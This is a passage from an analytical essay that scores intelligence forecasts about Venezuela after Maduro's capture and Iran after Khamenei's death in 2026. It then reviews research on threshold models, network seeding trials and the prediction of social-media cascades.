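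Each country is a single case, so there is no average effect size to forecast. The scores below therefore cover only direction (whether the ruling group keeps power, or whether order holds) and path (who takes over, how and when).

### Venezuela: a forecast of chaos

During Donald Trump's first term, American officials ran war games to see what Maduro's fall might set off. Crowley (2025), in *EE. UU. simuló el derrocamiento de Maduro*, reports that the results pointed to violence, with military units, political factions and jungle guerrillas fighting for control of the country. Douglas Farah, a security consultant who took part in several of the games, wrote after one in 2019 that a coup, an uprising or a foreign intervention would bring "chaos for a sustained period of time with no possibility of ending it", according to Latin Times. The Pentagon also commissioned a report on the question,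 according to WBUR's *With Maduro gone, what could happen in Venezuela?* (2026).

The struggle for control did not follow. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as interim president on 5 January, and the same group was still governing in December.

The games had not considered a special operation that seized Maduro and left nearly everyone else in office. Farah had expected a sudden change at the top to bring down the chain of command, but it survived the removal of Maduro and his wife. A defender of the games could reasonably say that their forecasts were about the fall of a regime, and the January raid removed only a president. But "foreign intervention" is a broad phrase, and anyone planning a raid in 2025 would have looked to these games for guidance. How a leader is removed seems to matter as much here as it did for the Mexican cartels, where Zambada's betrayal and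 El Mencho's death in a raid were followed by very different events.

Other forecasters also failed to foresee how Maduro would be removed. The American think tank CFR ranked four scenarios for Venezuela, from a long stalemate through two kinds of coup to the collapse of the state, and in none of them did a foreign power seize the president. On 20 October 2025 the risk consultancy RANE (2025) judged an American operation targeting Maduro "highly unlikely" in the following three to six months, but it happened 75 days later. One miss is little evidence about RANE's calibration. But if the consequences of removing a leader depend on the method, and nobody expects the method, a careful forecast may be about the wrong event.

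A classified CIA assessment was more accurate, correctly predicting the general direction of events and part of how they unfolded. Its analysts concluded that senior Maduro loyalists, including Rodríguez, were best placed to maintain stability if he lost power. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, they named two other regime figures alongside her and did not address how Maduro might lose power.

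This is not a clean test, because the forecast helped to bring about the outcome it described. Reuters' *CIA brief warns Maduro allies likely to hold stability after power shift* (2026) cites sources who said the assessment was one reason Trump backed Rodríguez over the opposition leader María Corina Machado. Nobody knows whether Machado could have kept order with the same American support, or whether Rodríguez could have done so without it. The assessment also became public only after the capture, whereas the war games had been in the newspapers since November.

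Forecasters who wrote just after the raid already knew how Maduro had been removed. Janes, which later made the detailed predictions about El Mencho's cartel, judged that the ruling party was likely to retain control, and it has. An academic writing in Fortune (2026) described "five broad scenarios" that all seemed likely, which are hard to score without a probability for each. ACLED's *Q&A* (2026) listed further American action, unrest, power struggles and armed groups as risks to Rodríguez. Such a list helps people prepare, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

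### Venezuela by December

The American plan for Venezuela had three stages: stabilisation, recovery and a transition to democracy. Rodríguez's 180-day mandate was due to expire on 3 July, and it was unclear what would follow, according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). Two earthquakes had killed more than 2,500 people nine days before that date. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reports that at the end of October she was still in office and promising elections without giving a date. Machado had returned a few days earlier, and Scripps News' *Venezuela's opposition leader Machado returns after months in exile* (2026) describes deepening doubts about democracy at the time.

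Otero (2026), in *Rubio dice que en diciembre estarán las instituciones básicas para las elecciones*, reports that in November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he expected elections in the third quarter of 2027. By 6 December there was still no election date and Machado could not stand. The government had freed almost two-thirds of its political prisoners but held more than 350. Jacquelin (2026), in *Las dos incógnitas que desvelan a Venezuela*, writes that most progress had come in oil deals. He found that most Venezuelans regard free elections and a Machado presidency as inevitable, but have no idea when or how they will come about.

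The CIA's forecast would count as a success if the capture were judged by whether order held, but the operation would disappoint anyone who had expected democracy within the year. Washington also kept up its pressure on Caracas all year, so the calm can't be credited to the removal of one man.

### Four forecasts for Iran

The Iranian case is more informative because several agencies in two countries made conflicting forecasts. Mass protests broke out in Iran in December 2025, and the government killed large numbers of demonstrators. Some Israeli officials took the protests as a sign that the regime was close to falling.

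The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was the chief advocate of trying to bring down the Iranian regime. The Israeli news site Ynet has described the plan, though parts remain secret. Under the plan, about 15,000 Kurdish fighters would enter from the west after the opening airstrikes, with Israeli air support, and gather recruits until 150,000 to 200,000 people were advancing on Tehran. Other minorities would rise up, and crowds would fill the streets. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former president with whom the Mossad had been in contact, would be available as a new leader. The Mossad was forecasting each step as well as the outcome, which was demanding because Kurdish factions, Iranian civilians, Ahmadinejad and the American government all had to act as expected. The Mossad told critics that the Kurds did not have to conquer Iran, only keep the regime's forces busy while the public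 overthrew the government.

Israeli military intelligence thought the regime was unlikely to collapse. Its analysts argued that the Kurds were hard to rely on, that the extent of American support was "unclear", and that the regime would shut down the internet, making a revolution difficult to coordinate. They also warned that a failed attempt would make Iran more likely to rush to build a nuclear weapon. According to Ynet's *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short*, analysts in both countries doubted that civilians would rise up while under sustained attack.

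In the two weeks before the war, the CIA assessed that if Khamenei died, hardliners from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite force that protects clerical rule, would probably replace him. Banco (2026) also reports in *Exclusive-Prior to Iran attacks, CIA assessed Khamenei would be replaced* that the agency was not certain of any scenario.

In February, the National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to produce a new government, even if the leadership died. Price and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*, report that the council thought no opposition coalition was strong or united enough to take over, and that the establishment would try to preserve continuity.

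### What happened after 28 February

The opening strikes killed Khamenei and an estimated 40 officials, including senior military and intelligence figures. About a week later the leading clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Iranians did not rise up, which officials in Washington and Jerusalem attributed to fear of the security forces. The sceptics' reasoning was similar, but they had pointed to fear of bombs.

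About a week into the war, Trump stopped the Kurdish operation, reportedly after a call from Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The Mossad then improvised a substitute within 48 hours. Israeli aircraft hunted for militia checkpoints. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to take to the streets at the Persian New Year, but they stayed at home.

By the summer, according to Ynet, the strikes had badly damaged Iran's missile industry and nuclear programme, but the regime was still "ruling with an iron fist". Since the previous summer, it had also gained control of the Strait of Hormuz, a waterway vital to the world's oil trade. A correct forecast of who would govern Iran could still miss this change, which was perhaps the most important consequence for the rest of the world.

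According to Oghbai (2026), in *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei’s Religious Credentials*, Mojtaba Khamenei was still supreme leader on 2 December, and the clerical establishment was trying to build up his religious standing. The article comes from an exiled opposition group that wants the regime gone, so its interpretation of events needs caution, but the group has no obvious reason to claim he was still leader if he wasn't.

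### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Grade | By early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| War games: prolonged chaos after Maduro | Direction, with some path | The same ruling group in control | Wrong, though for a kind of removal the games had not considered |
| CIA: Maduro loyalists best placed to keep order | Direction, with names | Rodríguez in office for 11 months | Right, but the forecast influenced the result |
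| National Intelligence Council: a new government in Iran unlikely | Direction | No new regime | Right so far |
| Israeli military intelligence: low chance of collapse | Direction | No collapse | Right so far |
| Israeli military intelligence: failure raises the nuclear danger | Direction | Many experts think the new leader is considering a bomb | Open |
| CIA: Revolutionary Guard hardliners replace Khamenei | Path | His son holds the title, and the Guards may hold much of the power | Partly right |
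| Mossad: unrest, quickly | Path | No uprising | Wrong |
| Mossad: regime change in one to three years | Direction, with a deadline | No regime change | Open until early 2029 |

The CIA's forecast about the Guards is hard to score because the result depends on what "replace" means. The new supreme leader is a cleric's son who had never held government office. But Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, reports that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures think the Guards may now dominate the main decisions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes rule by a group of military, clerical and civilian figures. So the CIA was right about the kind of people who would gain power, but less clearly right about who would hold the office.

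The Mossad appears twice because accounts of its promise differ. American officials told the New York Times that the Mossad's chief, David Barnea, had said Israel could "quickly" help stir up opposition, possibly leading to the government's collapse. If that meant within days or weeks, the forecast had failed by the end of March. But the Mossad's presentation to Israeli ministers on the eve of the war put the timeframe at "one to three years". One minister nevertheless told Ynet that they had understood it to mean "rapid and sweeping regime change".

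Under the longer deadline, the regime's survival until December tells us very little. Suppose the Mossad had meant a 50% chance of collapse within 36 months, with the same risk in every month. Just over nine months have passed, and the chance that the regime would still be standing after nine is

0.5^(9/36) ≈ 84%

So we should expect the regime to still be in power now even if the forecast was good. Both accounts may also be true, because Barnea could have promised unrest soon and regime change later. A planner who leaves the event or the deadline vague can usually find a reading under which the forecast has not yet failed.

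Being right about Iran's survival is not strong evidence of skill either. If the sceptics had given collapse within nine months a 20% chance and the optimists had given it 60%, survival would have been 80% likely on the sceptics' view and 40% likely on the optimists', which favours the sceptics by two to one. (These numbers are invented, because the leaked forecasts used words such as "low" and "unlikely".) A reader who began by trusting both equally should now give the sceptics' view a probability of about 67%, a modest increase from 50%. Someone who knew nothing about Iran and assumed that governments tend to survive would have done just as well. The sceptics' reasons deserve more credit than their verdict, because their remark about uncertain American support was specific and turned out to matter.

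### The plan that was never fully tried

The Mossad can reasonably reply that nobody tested its plan. The Kurdish fighters were ready to move at 48 hours' notice but never got the order, and other assets and allies also stayed unused. Many of those involved argue that the plan could have worked if Washington had not changed its mind.

The reply is right about one thing. The failure of an improvised substitute does not show what a coordinated attack would have done, and Ynet's own judgment is that there is too little public information to settle the matter. However, a decision-maker before the war needed to know the chance that the plan would succeed, and that included the chance that someone would stop it:

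P(success) = P(plan goes ahead) × P(success if it goes ahead)

If each of two allies had a 70% chance of continuing to support the plan, it would have had a 49% chance of going ahead. Even if it was then 60% likely to work, its overall chance of success would have been 29%. The Mossad's reply defends the plan's chance of working once it went ahead, but doesn't address the risk of losing an ally. That risk was at least partly foreseeable, because Turkey has long opposed Kurdish armed groups and Erdoğan was on good terms with Trump. This is easier to see in hindsight, but Israeli military intelligence had raised doubts about American support beforehand.

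Accounts also differ on how well the plan was going before Trump intervened. One minister told Ynet that the Mossad had already failed to deliver much of what it promised. If so, the American veto interrupted a plan already in trouble, though a minister who voted for the war has his own reasons to blame the Mossad.

Almost everything known about these forecasts comes from people with a stake in how the forecasts are judged. Officials whose warnings came true have an incentive to leak them, and officials who were wrong can keep quiet, so the published record probably makes the sceptics look more accurate than they were. Israeli accounts also conflict about whether the warnings reached decision-makers. The army says it presented its doubts orally and in writing, several ministers say they never heard them, and the Mossad says military intelligence cooperated and did not object.

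The dates of the leaks help a little in judging which forecasts hindsight may have influenced. Reuters published the CIA's view on the day of the strike, before anyone knew who would succeed Khamenei, and newspapers had described the Venezuelan war games six weeks before the raid. These two forecasts are the least suspect, and one was partly right while the other was wrong. The National Intelligence Council's assessment dates from February, but Price and Jalonick reported it on 9 March, a day after the clerics chose Mojtaba. The Israeli assessments emerged later still.

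Even perfect records would not isolate the effect of removing one person. In Iran, the attackers also killed dozens of other officials and bombed the country for weeks, and the government had crushed an uprising shortly before. Khamenei's death may well have weakened the regime while the foreign attack rallied its defenders, or the reverse. Two countries are far too few to separate such effects, and these events do not measure how often intelligence agencies are right in general.

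### Successors with shorter records

Killing Khamenei also made Iran harder to predict. He had been supreme leader since 1989, so analysts had almost 37 years of his decisions to study, including his responses to sanctions, protests and attacks. His son Mojtaba was barely known to Iranians when he took over and had never held a government position, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. By June he had issued about a dozen written messages but had not appeared in public. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that in July he missed his father's main funeral ceremonies and did not send a message. Israeli officials believed Mojtaba was badly wounded.

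A simple calculation shows what a forecaster loses. Suppose a leader has backed down in 12 of 40 comparable confrontations. The estimated chance that he will back down next time is 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 7 percentage points

With only four confrontations, the standard error would be about 23 points, so even a rough guess about whether he usually gives way would be unreliable. If there were none, the forecaster would have to decide which other people are similar to him and rely on what they have done. Real confrontations are not independent trials with the same odds, so the true uncertainty is larger in both cases, but a long record still leaves less of it than a short one.

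Outsiders reached very different views of Iran's new leadership. In March, observers thought Mojtaba was even more hardline than his father. In June, Trump called the new leadership "smart" and "very rational". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a hardliner can be rational and a group can contain several kinds of people. If a group now makes the decisions, a forecaster needs to know what each member wants and how they bargain with each other.

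Rodríguez was better known, and the CIA had been able to assess her in advance. But her record came from serving as Maduro's vice president. On the morning of the raid she demanded that Trump prove Maduro was alive, and within days she said she was willing to cooperate with Washington. Her years of loyalty to Maduro would have been a poor guide to how she would act without him, under threat from the country that had captured him.

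A planner's forecasts therefore get worse when the plan depends on them most. A plan with several steps relies on a model of the group built before the first step. If that step removes the person whose behaviour the planner understood best, the later steps depend on guesses about people nobody has watched in power.

### Finding a leader and foreseeing what follows

The agencies that disagreed so widely about Iran's future were very good at finding its leaders. In the days before the war, the CIA reportedly located Khamenei with "high fidelity", according to *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. AI systems also reportedly helped to locate leaders.

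Analysts can check an estimate of a person's location against other sources, and they soon learn if they were wrong, so over many searches they find out how far to trust their methods. The consequences of a leader's death are harder to forecast because they depend on what thousands of people later decide to do, partly in response to one another and to the planner. Feedback is also slow, and cases are so rare that an agency may never learn how well calibrated its forecasts are. An AI system's skill at finding people would therefore be almost no evidence that it could predict what would happen after an attack on them.

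The two skills are easy to confuse because success at the first is so visible. RUSI's commentary argues that Maduro's relatively bloodless capture inflated Trump's expectations for Iran, and that the administration thought killing the leadership would probably bring a quick victory. American officials had heard the Israeli plan on 11 February, 17 days before the war began, and according to later reports the CIA's director called it "ridiculous". Sceptical assessments were available, but decision-makers tend to prefer the most optimistic forecast.

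## Seeding experiments and the predictability of cascades

Unlike intelligence agencies, researchers who study how news or a habit spreads can repeat their experiments. They can offer the same product to a few people in each of many villages, vary how they choose those people, and compare the results. Seeding means introducing information or a behaviour to a few people (the seeds) in the hope that it spreads. Seeding trials test whether a planner who knows something about a network can start a larger cascade than one who picks people at random. Researchers can also use records of online sharing, which cover hundreds of millions of cascades, to test whether anyone can forecast how far a particular cascade will go.

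### A riot that depends on one person

Much of this work is based on the theory in Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of other people who must do something before she does it too. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while someone with more to lose from an arrest may wait until 80 others have joined.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks but nobody else joins in. The two crowds differ by only one person, but newspapers would describe the first as radicals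 and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

For any crowd, the share of people rioting at one moment determines the share at the next:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. A planner therefore has to know how thresholds are distributed, not just their average. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased their standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Just past a standard deviation of 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

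Everybody in the square can see everybody else, so all 100 people are equally central, and a map of the network could not identify the decisive person, whose threshold is 1. But the choice of whom to remove matters a great deal, because removing the person with threshold k leaves exactly k rioters: one if k is 1, 50 if k is 50, and 99 if k is 99. To make that choice, a planner would need to know what each person would do in a situation that may never have arisen before.

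Knowing the distribution of thresholds in the population would not be enough either. Suppose that 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and that crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these crowds would contain nobody with threshold 0, and that another 14% would contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. More than half of the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

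Friendships make the outcome even harder to predict. Someone who will join once half the crowd is rioting stays out if she sees 48 rioters among 100 people. But if 20 of those people are her friends, 15 of them are rioting, and she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, she in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. When Granovetter's team added random friendships to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter.

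Real people are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each simulated person make occasional mistakes, joining with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage of the group already taking part. They mostly set m at 0.2, so that people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. They drew random crowds of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical point. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the crowds rioted almost to the last person and the rest failed to take off. With occasional mistakes, every crowd reached full participation within about 25 steps, because sooner or later somebody joined too early and bridged the gap.

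So a little unpredictability in individuals can make a large group more predictable. In groups of ten, though, outcomes stayed nearly as varied as before. A single person's threshold may therefore matter a good deal in an office like Maria's but very little in a city. Mistakes also started some riots in crowds with too few instigators, which made those outcomes harder to predict. A planner hoping to stop a large movement by removing its instigator would have to consider that someone else might start it by accident.

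### Do influential people start larger cascades?

Granovetter's square has no influential people, because everyone is equally visible. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, added them by simulating networks of 10,000 people. Each person adopts a new idea once the fraction of her contacts who have adopted it reaches her threshold, which averages 18% in the main example. Watts and Dodds called the tenth of people who influence the most others "influentials", and compared the cascades started by influentials with those started by an average person.

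Whether a large cascade was possible depended mainly on the whole network. If people had too few contacts, the idea had too few paths to spread far, and if they had too many, a single adopter among those contacts was not enough to persuade anyone. Large cascades were possible only between these extremes, where almost anyone could start one. In networks where the average person influenced three others, an influential directly influenced about six but started cascades that were barely larger than average.

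One reason is that people with many contacts are harder to persuade in this model. With a threshold of 18%, someone with five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, but someone with twelve contacts adopts only after three do. Cascades therefore spread at first mostly through people who are easy to influence. In some networks made up of close-knit groups, influentials started smaller cascades than average, because their contacts also tended to be well connected and hard to persuade.

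Influentials had a larger advantage, however, in networks where cascades were only just possible. The advantage was greatest when Watts and Dodds also made influence very unequal, so that one person might influence more than 100 others while the average stayed at three. When cascades were only just possible in such a network, influentials started cascades more than ten times as large as average, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people. Watts and Dodds doubted that many people have this much personal influence, as distinct from influence through the media.

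They also tried a rule in which an idea spreads from contact to contact like an infection, and well-connected people catch it more easily. Influentials still started somewhat larger cascades, but their advantage in cascade size was always smaller than their advantage in the number of people they influenced directly.

Watts and Dodds compare large cascades to forest fires, whose size nobody attributes to the particular spark that started them. They say that people who seem in hindsight to have started a social change may simply have been in the right place at the right time. Anyone who studies past successes to learn whom to target could therefore be misled. But the networks Watts and Dodds studied were invented, because almost no data existed on who influences whom, and they say that only real-world evidence can settle how much influential people matter.

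### Choosing villagers by their position

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, ran such a test with 5,773 people in 32 villages in rural Honduras. They introduced two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water, to 5% of the people in a village. For each product, they randomly assigned nine villages to each of three ways of choosing these seeds. In the first group, they chose seeds at random. In the second, they chose the people whom neighbours named most often as friends or relatives. In the third, they picked villagers at random, asked whom they knew, and gave the product to one of the people named.

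The third method finds well-connected people without a map of the network. It relies on the friendship paradox: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because popular people are counted among the friends of many others. In a group of five where one person knows the other four and they know only her, a randomly chosen person has 1.6 ties on average, while a randomly chosen friend of a randomly chosen person has 3.4.

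Each seed also received four tickets to give to people in other households, who could exchange a ticket and a small fee for the product at a local shop. Anyone who did so received four more tickets to pass on. The main measure was the share of available tickets that people redeemed.

| How the researchers chose seeds | Times others named them, relative to random seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
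|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Friends of random villagers | 1.4 | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Most often named | 2.2 | 61.0% | 55.9% |

For vitamins, a planner who mapped every village and chose the most central people would have done about five percentage points worse than one who chose at random. Kim and colleagues suggest that popular people tend to know one another, so the seeds may have kept reaching the same people. Choosing friends of random villagers spreads the seeds out.

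The method of choosing seeds made no detectable difference for chlorine. Villagers already knew chlorine as a laundry product, and purifying water with it takes several steps, whereas vitamins were popular and easy to take. A forecast based only on the network would have been the same for both products.

The vitamin trial had thousands of participants, but its result is less certain than if they had been independent, because each method was tested in only nine villages and people in the same village influence one another. In a model that allowed for differences between villages, the estimated redemption rate for first-round tickets was 65% higher when the seeds were friends of randomly chosen villagers than when they were randomly chosen villagers themselves (95% range 10% to 147%). For second-round tickets, it was 15% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The trial is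 therefore good evidence that the friends were better at passing on a ticket, but weaker evidence that they started longer cascades.

Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested the friend method on a much larger scale, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Christakis had also worked on the earlier trial. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and the care of young children. The researchers randomly assigned each village both a method of choosing households (at random or through friends) and a share of households to teach, from none to all. Two years after the start, they surveyed everyone, including people in households that had received no visits.

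Choosing households through friends reduced the number that health workers had to visit to reach a given level of uptake in the village. Effects reached the friends of friends of the people taught. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and better-educated people passed on more. The share of households needed also differed by outcome, so no single figure would have suited the whole programme.

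The trial measured 117 outcomes and found significant effects on untaught households for 18 of them. If each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, about six would have looked significant even if nothing had spread, so some of the 18 may be flukes, but probably not most. For the other 99, a planner who counted on a cascade would have seen no significant effect on those households. The trial did not include the most central villagers as a separate group, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse than the friends.

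Another way to find good seeds is to ask people who is good at spreading news. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and Jackson report two trials of this in India. In 213 villages in Karnataka, they told a few people about a raffle that anyone could enter with a free phone call. Villages averaged about 12 calls when the seeds were people their neighbours had nominated as good at spreading news, about 8 when the seeds were random, and 7 when they were respected elders. In the second trial, in 521 villages in Haryana, the news was about monthly vaccination camps. About 22% more children were vaccinated each month in villages with nominated seeds than in those with random ones.

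The elders' poor results show that planners can go wrong by treating status as influence. The villagers' success is consistent with Krackhardt and Hanson's finding that managers misjudge the ties of people outside their own circle, because the villagers only had to have noticed whose news reached them and did not need to describe the network.

The best choice of seeds also depends on how a behaviour spreads. If one contact is enough, it helps to scatter the seeds, but if people need encouragement from several contacts, scattered seeds may each be too isolated to persuade anyone. In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) randomly exposed people across a whole country to one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data, and found that signals from two friends strengthened each other. The best seeds for spreading a piece of news may therefore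 differ from the best seeds for encouraging a purchase, even in the same network.

### An algorithm that chose peer leaders

In all these trials, people designed a simple rule for choosing seeds, but in *Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth Experiencing Homelessness* (2021), Wilder and colleagues let an AI system choose them. Their trial is probably the closest thing to a field test of the AI planners described earlier, which learned on a computer to break up networks.

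The trial enrolled 713 young people at drop-in centres in a large American city. Staff trained some of them as peer leaders, who encouraged their friends to use condoms and get tested for HIV. In one group, the algorithm chose the peer leaders. In a second, the researchers chose those with the most social ties, which was standard practice in public health. A third group had no peer leaders. Key HIV risk behaviours fell significantly in the group with the algorithm's choices but not in the other two.

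The algorithm was designed to work with poor information. It needed only a sample of the young people to name their friends, not a map of the whole network. Nobody knew how strongly friends influenced each other, so it looked for choices that would work reasonably well whether that influence was strong or weak. As training went on, it took account of who had turned up. A planner that allows for uncertainty in this way avoids some of the problems that Yeung and colleagues found when they hid part of a criminal network.

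The result is encouraging for AI planning, but it does not show how much better the algorithm was than the standard method. A change can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two changes are similar. For example, if risky behaviour fell by 10 percentage points in one group and 6 in the other, each with a standard error of 4, only the first fall would be significant. But the 4-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 5.7, so it would not be significant. Friends also influence each other, so 713 young people provide far fewer than 713 independent observations.

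The trial compared the results of different choices, so it did not test whether the algorithm could forecast how many people would change their behaviour. A planner can choose better than a simple rule and still be wrong about the size of the effect. The algorithm also had a narrow task, choosing among people willing to help while trained staff did the rest.

### A few more random seeds

In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi prove that in many kinds of network, and for some common models of how information spreads, choosing slightly more seeds at random can reach more people than choosing the best possible seeds. They find the same in simulations on several real networks.

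Suppose a piece of news has a 60% chance of taking off if a planner tells one random person, and that once it takes off it reaches about the same number of people whoever started it. Telling three random people then gives a chance of

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

that it takes off, and telling five gives 99%. A perfect planner with a complete map would find one person who makes success certain, but could gain only a few percentage points over somebody who told three people at random. Mapping the network may well cost more than telling two extra people.

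The argument applies to things that pass easily from one contact to the next. It is weaker for behaviours that need encouragement from several people, because a few random seeds may be too far apart to reinforce one another. It also does not apply when extra seeds are expensive. It is strongest against expensive network mapping, rather than against all targeting. In the Honduran vitamin trial, choosing friends of random villagers as seeds raised redemption by eight percentage points with the same number of seeds, and it took only one extra question per seed.

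### Forecasts made before a cascade starts

Seeding trials measure average effects. To test whether one particular item's success or failure is predictable, an experimenter would ideally release it several times into identical worlds. In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts came close to this with the Music Lab, a website where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

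Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads. Different songs became hits in different worlds, which should not have happened if quality determined success. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. Success was also more unequal in these worlds than among visitors who could not see the counts.

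Quality still mattered. The songs that did best among the independent visitors rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but results for the rest varied widely. A forecaster who knew exactly how much people liked each song could have predicted roughly which songs would do better. To predict the winner in a particular world, she would also have needed to know what the first few visitors happened to choose. Macy and Evtushenko cite the experiment to show how much can depend on such early choices.

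Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, measured how well models could predict the number of times a tweet would be retweeted. They used 852 million tweets containing links, posted by about 51 million people in February 2015. They trained the models on the first three weeks of data and tested them on the last week. The models could use only information available before the tweet appeared, such as its topic, the author's number of followers and how often the author's earlier tweets had been retweeted.

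They scored forecasts with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The best model scored 0.42 on all the tweets and 0.48 on those with complete information. Even at 0.48, its typical error was 72% (√0.52) of the error from always predicting the average. Models that used only the tweet's content and its link's past success scored well below 0.05. A model that used only the author's past success scored nearly as well as one that used all the information.

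The model in an earlier Twitter study, described by Martin and colleagues, was well calibrated on average but often wrong about individual tweets. It explained only about a third of the variation in the size of individual cascades (R² of 0.34), but its average predicted sizes matched the average actual sizes almost perfectly (R² of 0.98).

The unexplained half could reflect luck or missing information. Martin and colleagues think much of it is luck, because forecasts based on an author's past success barely improved when they added many other details. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since all those details might leave out the same important thing. Their measures of content were crude, and a current language model that reads the tweet might find more in it. Their result also improved on 0.34, so their 2016 score is not necessarily a permanent limit.

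To find out how accurate forecasts could be, they simulated cascades in an artificial network of 7 million accounts, where they could know everything except how chance would turn out. With perfect knowledge, forecasts could be much better than any made with real data. But small errors in that knowledge, or modest differences in how appealing the posts were, reduced accuracy substantially.

A simple calculation shows why small errors can matter so much. If each share of a post leads on average to R further shares, and R is below 1, the expected total, including the original post, is

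1 / (1 − R)

The average cascade size is 5 when R is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. A planner who estimates R at 0.9 when it is really 0.95 is only about 5% too low, but will forecast half the true average size. Individual cascades also vary widely around the average, since a post can stop spreading at once if the first few people ignore it.

### Forecasts made once a cascade is under way

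Forecasts improve once a cascade has started, as Hofman and colleagues noted. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 photos on Facebook that people had reshared at least five times. After the first five reshares, their model predicted whether a photo would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the model.

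The speed of the reshares was the most useful information, giving 78% accuracy on its own. Information about the person or page that first posted the photo gave 64%, and the photo's content only 56%. Accuracy rose a little as the model was given more of a cascade, even though it then had to predict more growth. But the task was easier than forecasting a photo's success before anyone had reshared it, because it excluded photos with fewer than five reshares and the model only had to predict whether the number would double.

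The study also shows that good forecasts are compatible with the Music Lab results. When different people independently posted the same photo on Facebook, the resulting cascades differed greatly in size. After watching how each began, Cheng and colleagues could still predict with good accuracy which would become the largest. The photo alone did not determine a cascade's size, but the effects of early luck were visible in how the cascade began.

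*SEISMIC* (Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2015) predicted the final number of retweets. Its model repeatedly estimates how likely people are to retweet a post when they see it, and combines this with the number of followers who have been exposed. For reasonably popular tweets, its forecast of the final count was off by about 25% after ten minutes and 15% after an hour. A list of 500 tweets that the model chose ten minutes after they were posted included 78 of the 100 that were eventually retweeted most.

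Even then, the model could not forecast a cascade's final size while it was growing explosively, with each share leading on average to more than one further share. The final size depends on when that growth slows. Zhao and colleagues could recognise this state but had to wait for it to end. Later events can also change a cascade's course. In one of their examples, the carmaker Chevrolet's account retweeted a joke about the death of the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi about half an hour after it appeared, which may have kept the joke popular for longer.

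Most neural-network forecasters built since then also use data from the beginning of a cascade to predict the rest. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking", and point out that it helps a company decide which posts to promote but doesn't show how to make something succeed. Peeking can still help a planner who can act in small steps. A health agency can introduce vitamins to a few people, watch for a month and add more seeds if the idea isn't spreading. Someone who kills or dismisses a person can also watch what follows, but can't undo the first step.

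### Starting a cascade and removing a person

The seeding trials are direct evidence about plans to persuade or recruit someone. When a programme resembles one already tested, a planner can use them to predict the direction of the effect, and sometimes its average size. Well-chosen seeds will often spread easy, welcome things somewhat better than random ones. The advantage was 12% for vitamin tickets and 22% for vaccinations. Those gains are useful to a health agency, but a planner trying to steer an institution through one person would need much larger and more dependable cascades.

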